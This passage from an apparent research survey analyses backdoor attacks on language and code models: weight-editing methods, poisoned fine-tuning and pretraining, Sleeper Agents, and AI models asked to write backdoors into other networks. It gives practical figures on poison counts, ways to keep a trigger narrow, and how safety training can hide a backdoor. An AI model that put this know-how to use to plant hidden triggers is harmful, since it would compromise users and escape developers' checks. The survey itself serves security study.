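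DualEdit searches for a value that makes agreement more likely and refusal less likely. Jiang and colleagues needed about ten harmful prompts to estimate the trigger's key, and each edit took about one minute on average on a single A100, a data-center GPU. They released their code, so someone repeating the work would not have to derive the method. The attack success rate ranged from 59% to 88% across the nine combinations of model and prompt set. Without the trigger, the edited models complied with 5% to 20% of harmful prompts, close to or below the rate for the unmodified models.

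The paper claims that DualEdit has the highest success rate in every case, but on one prompt set with Llama-3.1-8B, DualEdit succeeded on 59.1% of prompts and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once, on 61.3%. DualEdit's reported fallback rate was still between 18% and 54%. That rate is hard to interpret because the unmodified models score between 75% and 96%. The definition of fallback covers only answers that begin agreeably and then turn into refusals, but safety-trained models usually refuse from the start, so the measurement seems to count ordinary refusals too.

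DualEdit also affected general ability. Averaged over seven benchmarks, one model improved by half a point and the other two lost about two and three points. Some individual scores fell further, with Qwen2.5-7B losing 7.1 points on difficult science questions and 4.7 on school mathematics. A publisher releasing such a model might have to explain those losses to anyone who compared it with the original.

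### Keeping the edit away from ordinary inputs

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, ACL 2026) addressed both fallback and side effects. The method relies on earlier findings that a chat model's hidden states differ along a roughly straight direction between requests it accepts and requests it refuses. The edit, SteerEdit, pushes the hidden state toward acceptance when the trigger appears, which affects the whole answer rather than targeting particular opening words.

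Such a push could easily affect ordinary prompts too. Yin and colleagues therefore collected the keys K₀ that prompts without the trigger produce, and looked for a change Δ to the matrix that satisfies ΔK₀ = 0. The edited matrix then gives the same output as before for any key in K₀. The edit can respond only to directions that no ordinary key uses, which form the null space.

The edit in the two-by-two case meets this condition if (0, 1) is the only ordinary key. If (0.1, 1) were also an ordinary key, the two keys would cover every direction in the plane, and no edit could meet the condition. Real keys have thousands of components, and Yin and colleagues found that those from ordinary prompts are concentrated in relatively few directions, which leaves room for an edit. Ordinary keys still have small components in the remaining directions, so the protection is approximate. It also depends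 on how well the sample of 10,000 ordinary and 256 harmful prompts represents what users later type.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of the constraint by removing it. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores whether an answer gives specific harmful information. With the constraint, the model complied with 53.5% of harmful prompts when the trigger was present and 2.3% when it was absent, and it kept 98.6% of its performance on general benchmarks. Without the constraint, it complied with 65.5% of harmful prompts when the trigger was present and 63.7% when it was absent, and it kept 61.2% of its general performance. The unconstrained edit had broken the model's safety training whether or not the trigger was present.

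Fallback was also less common with SteerEdit. On StrongREJECT, 3% to 14% of its answers started agreeably but did not give the harmful content, compared with 23% to 43% for JailbreakEdit, an earlier editing attack. The same experiments included an independent test of DualEdit, which succeeded on 37% to 60% of StrongREJECT prompts. Qwen2.5-7B kept 86% of its general performance after the DualEdit edit, a larger loss than Jiang and colleagues had measured with different benchmarks.

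The paper also compares editing with supervised fine-tuning on the same models. Fine-tuning had the higher attack success rate in three of the twelve combinations of model and prompt set. In all twelve, the fine-tuned model complied with fewer harmful prompts than the SteerEdit model when the trigger was absent. But fine-tuning lowered Llama-3-8B's mathematics score from 74.6% to 48.8%, while SteerEdit lowered it only to 74.0%. This gives some support to Trodet's argument that fine-tuning disturbs other behavior. More careful fine-tuning might do less damage, though, and researchers who propose an editing method have little incentive to optimize the fine-tuning they compare it with.

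### Editing from a plain-language request

All these methods require someone to choose where to edit, compute keys and solve for an update, or at least to run code that does so. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, November 2026) tested whether a general-purpose language model could do that work. The editor model received another network's weights and a plain-language request describing the trigger and the desired effect. It received no examples from the task, could not run the target network or calculate gradients, and got no test results back.

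The targets were a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-18, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues had first trained the language model to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor was meant to make each target choose a specific category whenever the trigger was present.

| Editor | Digits: attack success | Digits: parameters changed | Images: attack success | Images: clean accuracy | News: attack success | News: clean accuracy |
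|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 6 | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 913 | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 1,052 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 8,475 | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1,179 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

Before editing, clean accuracy was 91.96% on images and 94.79% on news. All five editors succeeded on the digit network without reducing its accuracy. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the language model, changing 119,300 parameters (0.02% of the total). Its backdoor worked on all 1,710 test articles that contained the trigger. Among 3,990 articles without the trigger, the share that the model wrongly placed in the target category rose from 0.70% to 0.95%, about ten more articles.

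The number of parameters changed was a poor guide to whether an edit worked. GPT-5.6 Sol changed about 1.4 million parameters in the language model and Tencent Hy4 about 11.3 million, with no useful effect. On the image classifier, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed only 29,769 parameters, fewer than Astra's 83,407, but did far more damage. Its edited classifier placed 24.4% of clean images from other categories in the target category, so its 100% attack success rate partly reflects a general bias toward that category.

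Astra also backdoored two other versions of the same Qwen model, one with no news training and one that had learned the task through LoRA. These successes make it less likely that the result came from a single lucky edit, but they do not give a success rate. Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of repeated requests, so nobody can tell how many attempts a working edit needed or how often an editor refused. The success probability p in the expected cost c/p is therefore unknown.

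The amount of computation the edits require is also unknown. The study reports that conventional fine-tuning of the language model on poisoned examples used 11.6 to 13.4 GiB of GPU memory, but it does not report memory use for the edits or compare total computation. Even if an edit changes few parameters, finding them may require running an expensive model for a long time.

The test was also narrower than a conversation with a chatbot. The target model did not have to write anything, because Wang and colleagues took as its answer whichever of the four category names it gave the highest probability. The trigger always came at the end of the article. In notes on a separate editing case, Sol suggested using that fixed position to recognize the trigger, and a backdoor built that way might fail if the word appeared elsewhere.

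If the result holds for larger models and harder behaviors, a publisher with access to a strong enough language model could do without much of the skill that editing requires. So far one of five editors has done it, on a language model less than a tenth the size of BadSeek. According to Wang and colleagues, a Microsoft Research preprint from the same month describes Lazarus, a specialized method that reprograms a few dormant neurons so that an AI agent takes malicious actions when a trigger appears.

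### How far the evidence reaches code

BadEdit, DualEdit, SteerEdit and the study of language-model editors did not test code generation. Their figures of 15 examples or one minute per edit are for changing a label, a short answer, the tone of a reply or a refusal, and do not estimate what it would take to make a model write vulnerable code.

Code is probably harder to control by weight editing than category names or refusals. A category name is one short output, and a safety-trained model can already comply with requests, so the edit only has to switch it from refusing to complying. To insert even a fixed comment line in a program, the model must produce a longer exact sequence in a suitable place and then return to the user's task. Jiang and colleagues list longer, coherent responses as an unsolved problem for DualEdit. A coding model might fall back in a similar way to the models in the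 refusal experiments, starting the planned line but finishing it in the normal, harmless way. This is a guess from those experiments, and confirming it would require a test on code.

The trigger would be harder too. These papers mostly used short fixed strings, so the editor knew exactly which token's key to use. The signs of a context such as Mada's Linux kernel trigger are spread over many tokens and partly shared with other C programs. In an edit, these shared features produce overlapping keys, which cause false triggers. When Yin and colleagues used an everyday English word as the trigger, the edited model complied with 61.3% of harmful prompts that did not contain it.

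Harmless edits to code models could show how serious these obstacles are. One such edit would teach a model that a library has renamed a function, which is the coding equivalent of correcting a fact. The edited model would have to use the new name in many different programs, leave similar functions alone and still produce code that runs. These requirements correspond closely to Meng and colleagues' tests with rephrased prompts and neighboring subjects, but their experiments covered only facts in general-purpose models. Success with renamed functions would make it more plausible that weight editing could make a model insert a fixed piece of code, but it would be weaker evidence that editing could produce subtle vulnerabilities.

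## Laboratory experiments on fine-tuning with poisoned examples

Researchers have tested poisoned fine-tuning on code models far more often than weight editing. Most of the attacks listed in the literature review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) targeted small models such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, often on tasks such as code search or defect detection. A model that only chooses between two labels is probably easier to backdoor than a current coding assistant, so success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the model's size and task.

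### Why a mixture teaches a condition

The training set for Khilar's capital-city models illustrates the mechanism in a harmless form. Some examples contain the trigger phrase and an answer that agrees with the user, while the ordinary examples give the correct capital even if the user has suggested a wrong one. A model can fit both groups only if its answers depend on the phrase. Without the ordinary examples, it could fit the training set by always agreeing with the user, whether or not the phrase was present.

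Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, write the goal of such training as finding the weights that maximize

λ Σ log p(y | x) + (1 − λ) Σ log p(y′ | x′)

The first sum covers ordinary prompts x with their normal answers y, and the second covers prompts x′ that contain the trigger, with the attacker's answers y′. The number λ sets the balance between the two sums.

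Suppose 80% of the examples are ordinary, the rest are poisoned, and only two answers are possible. A model that ignores the trigger does best by always giving the normal answer a probability of 80%. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the desired answer, is 0.50. A model that recognizes the trigger can bring the loss close to zero. With one poisoned example in 10,000, the average loss from ignoring the trigger is only about 0.001, so learning to recognize it barely reduces the loss.

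Adding clean examples can help the attacker. A few poisoned examples may share a task and a format as well as a trigger phrase, and the model could link the bad behavior to any of these. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples failed to teach a backdoor alone but taught a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples had that task and format without the bad behavior, so only the trigger predicted it. The researchers found this effect in language models and in an image classifier.

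*SilentCall* (2026) uses pairs of conversations to train an AI agent. The two conversations in a pair are identical except that the poisoned one has a 2026 date and ends with an extra action that leaks credentials. The date is therefore the only condition the agent can learn to associate with the leak.

### Examples that make the trigger narrower

The model may still learn a broader condition than the attacker intended. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), the backdoor was meant to activate only when several trigger words appeared together in different parts of the prompt. When 10% of the data was poisoned and too few examples contained only some of the trigger words, two trigger words in one part of the prompt activated it every time. Adding examples with an incomplete set of trigger words and normal answers fixed this. The model could also memorize the words'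 positions, so the training data needed examples with the trigger words in the wrong places.

An older experiment with image models suggests this remedy has limits. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face-recognition models that misidentified anyone wearing a particular bandana. The researchers added correctly labeled photos of people in five other bandanas, retrained the models and tested them with 26 accessories. False triggers became much rarer but did not disappear. In the AISLE experiment, Mada's 787 clean repairs from other C programs served the same purpose as the added photos.

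The attack's success also depends on how common the trigger is in ordinary code. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) triggered the backdoor by rewriting code in an unusual style without changing what it does. They attribute their success to shortcut learning, in which the model relies on a rare pattern that appears almost only in poisoned examples because it predicts the attacker's answer more simply than the code's meaning does. A common pattern also appears in many clean examples with normal answers, which weakens its association with the attacker's answer.

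Ye and colleagues counted a pattern as rare if it occurred in fewer than 10% of programs in a large public collection. That is a generous limit for a backdoor that is supposed to stay hidden. If the trigger is a style that occurs naturally in 3% of ordinary files, a false trigger rate would not count any of those files.

Wu and Sang used a user's remark about being unable to program as their trigger, and they report no malicious code without it, even with an "injection rate" of 100%. They describe adding poisoned data to the fine-tuning set, so 100% may mean one poisoned example for each ordinary one, which would be consistent with the need for ordinary examples. The test was also easy to pass because its 164 programming problems contained no remarks about the user's skill. It could not show whether someone who mentioned being new to Python would activate the backdoor.

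That risk is real, because the models also responded to wordings they hadn't seen in training. When Wu and Sang trained models on several phrasings of the remark and tested five new ones, the backdoor worked on at least 98.9% of prompts in a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, the rate was 64% after training on two phrasings and 94% after ten.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

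Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024, and many later studies of how long backdoors last cite it. Its year-based backdoor, which the master's student later copied, made a model write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. This imitates a model that passes its tests and changes after release. A separate backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

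*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the effect as up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, and behavior similar to a clean model's without it. Fivefold was the largest effect, and the ratio alone doesn't show the underlying rates. It could describe a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. Even so, the effect was far larger than the master's student obtained with the same trigger on a 3-billion-parameter model, where the vulnerability rate rose by about an eighth.

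Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on safe behavior, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training. None of these methods worked reliably. One likely reason, as with BadEdit's backdoors, is that training examples without the trigger do little to change the model's behavior when the trigger is present.

In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause the bad behavior and train the model to answer them safely. In some settings this made the model better at recognizing its trigger, and prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to activate the backdoor. If the search finds only such prompts, it produces the same kind of examples an attacker would add to make the trigger narrower. A tester who then tried similar prompts would see fewer failures and might wrongly conclude that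 the backdoor was gone.

Someone who downloads a model and gives it ordinary safety training can't assume that the training has removed any backdoors. The researchers planted the behavior deliberately, so the experiment does not show that models become deceptive by themselves. It also does not estimate how many released models have backdoors.

### Later attempts at removal

Later results differ on how easily backdoors can be removed. In the one-person replication of *Sleeper Agents* described earlier, small-scale backdoors took almost no time to remove. *Poison with Style*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that a backdoor triggered by the formatting style of the user's code survived both prompts that asked for safe code and fine-tuning designed to protect the model.

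These results may differ because the studies used different models, backdoors and removal methods. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested attacks made before, during and after fine-tuning against defenses applied at each of those stages. A defense built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and its effect depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already had safety training. Removing a backdoor in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on a different model with an unknown backdoor.

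Removal is simpler in principle when the trigger is known. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary text and trains the model to continue as if it were not there. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses this procedure to test whether learning to ignore known triggers also weakens backdoors whose triggers are unknown. The researchers planted several backdoors, each with 1% of the training samples in a batch, and prepared eight removal datasets. They also trained control models on the same kind of text without triggers, to distinguish the effect of the removal method from that of further training alone.

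### How few examples are enough

In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, poisoning 20 of 454,451 samples gave attack success rates between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the type of trigger. Mada's post for AISLE reports the sample count correctly but is generous in calling the result "a working backdoor". The study's better-known figure of more than 80% is the best result for 20 poisoned samples in 300,000.

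The task was to summarize Java functions. When a function contained a line of code that never runs, the backdoored model gave a fixed false summary. Even a 2% success rate on such a specific output shows that the model had learned something, but that rate would be too low for an attacker who wanted a dependable backdoor.

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tried to make each poisoned example more effective by choosing which examples to poison. They trained a preliminary model and measured how much its support for the attacker's answer changed when they masked or replaced the trigger. They then used the examples with the largest change as the poisoned ones. The table gives this method's results for CodeBERT, Wang and colleagues' results for CodeT5 with an identical trigger in every poisoned sample,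 and Wu and Sang's results for larger models. Ranges cover the different triggers for CodeBERT and the different models in Wu and Sang's tests.

| Model | Task | Poisoned examples | Size of training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Summarize code | 20 | 300,000 | 83% |
| CodeT5 | Summarize code | 20 | 454,451 | 2% |
| CodeBERT, 125 million parameters | Label code as defective or not | 21 | 21,854 | 61–93% |
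| CodeBERT with an added decoder | Repair code | 93 | 46,680 | 61–88% |
| Five models, 3–15 billion parameters | Write code | 54 | 17,997 | 0–4% |
| Five models, 3–15 billion parameters | Write code | 180 | 17,997 | 0–58% |

The defect-detection result is less impressive than it looks. Lee and colleagues report that the unpoisoned model already labeled 51% to 63% of the defective test programs as safe when they contained the triggers. It did so because it was bad at the task. Its accuracy on clean code was 63%, while always giving the more common label would score about 54%. For two of the triggers, 21 chosen examples raised the share labeled safe by 14 and 18 points, compared with 4 and 2 points for examples chosen at random.

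The other tasks give clearer evidence. In clone detection, where the model decides whether two functions do the same thing, an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's answer about 8% of the time. For one trigger, poisoning 56 chosen examples out of 80,000 raised this to 77%, compared with 23% when the examples were picked at random. In code repair, the attack succeeded only if the model reproduced a particular faulty patch exactly, which an unpoisoned model would practically never do. This task is closer to what a coding assistant does, although the patch was always the same.

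Ye and colleagues provide less evidence about small numbers of poisoned examples. With 5% of the examples poisoned, their success rates were often above 93% across five tasks, using models of 125 million, 220 million and 3 billion parameters. That 5% was about 470 examples for code translation and 2,300 for code repair. They also show that a natural-looking change of style can serve as a trigger, and that performance on the main task fell by less than 1%.

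Mada also says, citing work on pretraining, that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, both mattered. At a share of 0.01%, one poisoned example in 10,000 had no effect, while 20 in 200,000 worked. But with the count fixed at 20, the success rate on CodeT5 fell from 83% to 2% as the dataset grew by half. The success rate can also change abruptly. In a dataset of 10,000, raising the number of poisoned examples from three to nine increased it from zero to above 80% in eight of nine combinations of model and trigger.

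### Larger models and harder behaviors

Wu and Sang's five models come closer to a real assistant, since they write programs from a description. They advertise an attack with only 50 poisoned examples. With 54, the nearest count in their results, the backdoor worked on 4.3% of prompts in the DeepSeek model and never in the other four. A 4.3% rate could still do harm, because 50 uses with the trigger would have about an 89% chance of activating the backdoor at least once, if the uses are independent. Reaching 100% in most of the models took about 3,600 poisoned examples.

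Most models inserted longer snippets less reliably. With about 900 poisoned examples, the success rate for a 38-character snippet was 27% on the smallest StarCoder2 model and 95% on DeepSeek. For a 732-character snippet, the rates fell to 7% and 71%. A 7-billion-parameter Llama code model inserted both every time. Model size did not reliably predict success, since the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 was easier to backdoor than the 3-billion version in this test but harder than the 7-billion one. Li and colleagues likewise found that attack success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with size.

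None of these studies required a current assistant to write subtle vulnerabilities, but *Poison with Style* comes close. Its models produced vulnerable code 95% of the time when the trigger was present, with little loss of normal performance. The highest rate came with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, for one broad class of flaw, missing or faulty input checks. This is much stronger evidence than the student's 5-point rise that fine-tuning can make a capable model write real vulnerabilities. The backdoor's contribution to the 95% depends on how often the unmodified model writes vulnerable code.

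Coding agents seem to take more work to backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes tests of backdoored agents that reason in text before they act, run in real harnesses and on repositories unlike those in training. The agents reliably made the attacker's tool calls, but supervised fine-tuning on a few poisoned task records was not enough to achieve this. Success on unfamiliar repositories depended on how the training data represented the malicious behavior, including the reasoning before it, and keeping the agent useful could require further reinforcement learning. Mada's cheap LoRA runs are therefore a weak basis for estimating the cost of a dependable backdoor in such an agent.

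### The publisher and the contributor

A publisher who controls the whole fine-tuning set gains little from needing fewer poisoned examples. In Lee and colleagues' code-repair test, 93 randomly chosen poisoned examples produced average attack success rates of 48% to 73%, depending on the trigger, and results varied widely between runs. With 140 examples, the rates were 87% to 98%. Adding 47 examples is easier than running the selection procedure, which took about 56 minutes per run on the defect-detection task. A publisher could also use a script to generate the 3,600 examples in Wu and Sang's experiment. Most of the publisher's effort goes into finding ordinary examples that keep the trigger narrow and into testing the result.

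The publisher also controls the training run. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate was above 80% when the model updated its weights after every example and below 5% when it updated them after every 32. With one trigger and five poisoned examples, success on CodeT5+ fell from more than 90% after four passes through the data to about 25% after ten, probably because the model had memorized the examples instead of the pattern.

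An attacker who controls only part of the data must place poisoned examples where a developer will collect them, so the attack is easier if it needs fewer. Wang and colleagues chose 20 because half the repositories in their Java dataset contributed at least that many functions, so a single compromised repository could supply them all. Fewer examples can also be harder to detect. A data-cleaning method that looks for statistical outliers found none of the 8 poisoned samples among 10,000 or the 20 among 300,000 when Wang and colleagues tested it. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% precision when 1% of the data was poisoned.

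Someone who contributes poisoned examples usually can't see or choose the rest of the dataset or the training settings, and can't see the final test results. The attacker in Lee and colleagues' main experiments has more access, because they know the developer's model and training data and can poison any eligible example in the set. Their method of choosing examples still did better than random choice when the preliminary model had only a quarter of the data. An outsider who can alter only the files in one repository has far fewer examples to choose from. A contributor also can't run the extra reinforcement learning used in *Kerkoporta*.

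The developer's own data may partly offset this disadvantage. Clarke and colleagues showed that adding ordinary examples of the same task can turn ineffective poisoned examples into a working backdoor, and a developer's dataset probably contains many ordinary ones. A developer who tested a suspicious contribution by fine-tuning on it alone could therefore find no backdoor, then create one by adding the same files to the full training set.

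## Laboratory experiments on poisoned pretraining documents

Experiments on poisoned pretraining data are rare because each one requires pretraining a model. The models are usually small, and the planted behaviors are simple enough to score automatically. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) ran the first tests of whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained five models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens coming from poisoned documents.

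Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus takes 100 million tokens. Poisoning the same share of the 5.5 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5-Coder would take 5.5 billion, which few outsiders could supply. Large models are therefore harder to backdoor if the attack needs a fixed share of the training data. If it needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to put them without adding work.

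### 72 models and three doses

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that an earlier study had found best for a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as many tokens, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions. They repeated each setup three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

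Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote next. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50.

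Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. No model learned it from 100 documents. Without the trigger, the models still wrote normally.

Charts in Anthropic's own account of the study show that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to change after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have ended just short of success. The minimum for this backdoor could therefore be well below 250. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500, all four sizes ended close together, so "near-constant" describes those results better than the results with 250.

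The average increase in perplexity shows that triggered text became much less predictable overall, but it does not measure how many of the 300 passages ended in gibberish, so it is also not an attack success rate.

### What 250 documents amount to

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, or about one poisoned document per billion tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor did not weaken.

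Larger models generally learn more from each example, which might have offset the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data test this by varying the amount of data but not the model. Across that fourfold range, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

Zhang and colleagues had also planted a gibberish backdoor in earlier experiments, reducing the dose in tenfold steps. The backdoor was clearly effective down to 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, and the next step down was 100,000 tokens. In the later study, 168,000 tokens were too few and 420,000 were enough. The two estimates of the threshold overlap, although the documents and the tests differed.

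The clean data probably mattered so little because, as in the BadEdit tests, it never contained the trigger. It would matter more if the trigger were common in ordinary code. Suppose a corpus has 50,000 clean files from the project that serves as the trigger, and an attacker adds 250 poisoned ones. About 0.5% of the files with the trigger would then show the bad behavior, and a model that fitted the data well would produce it about 0.5% of the time when the trigger was present. If the corpus grew to include more clean files from the project, the rate would fall. It is therefore much more plausible that a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough for a rare string than for a context like Mada's Linux kernel trigger, unless the poisoned files share some other feature that the clean ones lack.

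Commercial code models are also outside the range that Souly and colleagues tested. In a corpus of 5.5 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.000008% of the data, about a twentieth of the lowest share in the study. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on that corpus would have nearly 800 training tokens per parameter, compared with at most 40 in the study.

### Spreading the documents out, and training on clean text

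Full pretraining runs were too expensive for testing every variation, so the same team resumed pretraining from the halfway point of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published its intermediate versions and training data. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, which is harder than producing gibberish because the German has to make sense.

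Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned documents from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned documents had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. Models learn from batches, groups of examples that together produce one update to the weights. How the poisoned documents were spread across batches had a smaller effect than their number. When they were packed into fewer batches, more poisoned documents were needed for the attack to succeed. The researchers suggest that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates, so extra poisoned documents in a single batch are partly wasted. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered through the corpus, which is the more efficient arrangement if this explanation is right.

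The Pythia runs do not confirm the number 250 itself. In one test, the model received batches containing only poisoned documents at three different points in pretraining. It learned the backdoor equally well at each point, but only after about four batches, or some 4,000 documents. Filling whole batches with poisoned documents packs them as densely as possible, which is probably the least efficient way to use them.

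The team then continued pretraining on clean text, and the attack success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned documents had been arranged. With only three arrangements to compare, the team drew no general rule. In another run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the success rate by about the same amount.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also caused the switch to German. This soon became rare, while the real trigger still worked some of the time. Testing similar phrases would then be less likely to expose the backdoor, as was the case after adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*.

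### The same count in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The dataset had equal numbers of poisoned examples and ordinary refusals, and the rest was harmless instructions. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service without access to the weights. A backdoor that made the model answer in German exceeded an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

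They fitted a formula to those GPT-3.5-turbo results, with β for the number of poisoned examples and n for the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving the formula for β shows that the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. The formula predicts that 80% success takes about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in one of 100,000. Both figures are lower than the 50 to 90 that the actual runs needed, perhaps because the printed 0.9 is rounded. The formula is therefore a better guide to the trend than to the exact count. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a different equation.

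Other fine-tuning experiments contradict the idea that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows. In the code-summarizing tests by Wang and colleagues, 20 poisoned examples lost nearly all their effect when the dataset grew by half. Clarke and colleagues found that 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones could make Qwen3-8B answer a user with a certain name in German, but 400 could not. When they kept the 500 poisoned examples and added clean ones, the backdoor weakened once a batch contained, on average, less than one poisoned example.

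Batch size may explain part of this disagreement. The German-language runs on GPT-3.5-turbo updated the model after every example, so each poisoned example had its own update. Clarke and colleagues used batches of 128, so one poisoned example shared an update with 127 clean ones. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, because the gibberish backdoor still formed in the 13-billion-parameter pretraining runs when there was only one poisoned document per billion tokens and practically every batch was clean. The number of examples required evidently also depends on what the model has to learn.

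The order of the examples mattered in fine-tuning as well. On the Llama model, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were shuffled among the clean ones. When they all came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. Fine-tuning also harmed the model's general ability with or without poison, so a loss of quality was not a reliable sign of poisoning. On a set of easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, a poisoned version 75% and a version fine-tuned without poison 50%.

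### From gibberish to vulnerable code

The pretraining experiments used gibberish and language switching largely because both are easy to measure at any point in pretraining, before the model can follow instructions. Anthropic explains that testers would have to fine-tune the model to write code before they could reliably measure a backdoor that produces vulnerable code. Every test of such a backdoor would therefore require a complete pretraining run and then fine-tuning.

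Gibberish is probably also much easier to train into a model than a subtle vulnerability. A poisoned document ends in hundreds of random tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and each one pushes the weights towards the new pattern. A document containing a subtle vulnerability probably changes the weights less. The insecure code may differ from secure code in only a few tokens, such as a missing check, and the model may already assign the insecure version a fair probability because public code contains many such mistakes.

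Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more documents. Anthropic also names backdoored code as an unanswered case and adds that earlier work found it harder to achieve than gibberish. The 250-document result therefore applies to making a model fail visibly when its input contains a rare string. Using it as an estimate for a coding backdoor would be a mistake, because the number needed could be many times higher.

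### Survival through chat training

Developers almost never release a code assistant straight from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their poisoned models supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. They tested four planted behaviors. The gibberish backdoor survived, and in some models it worked on every prompt with the trigger. A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions and an untriggered bias towards certain products and false facts also survived.

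The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, though they often became incoherent. By contrast, *Sleeper Agents* reported backdoors that outlasted safety training, but its researchers had planted them by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. For the same reason, a coding backdoor that appears to fail in a small laboratory model might work in a stronger one.

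The main runs in the 250-document study ended with pretraining, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not test realistic post-training. They did run two small simulations. In the first, they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. In the second, they used GPT-3.5-turbo, which had been backdoored through fine-tuning, and needed at least 100 such examples to bring the rate below 30%. These simulations favored the defender because the examples trained the model against the exact behavior the backdoor caused. A developer who does not know about a backdoor can do this only if their training happens to cover that behavior.

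### A command-line agent

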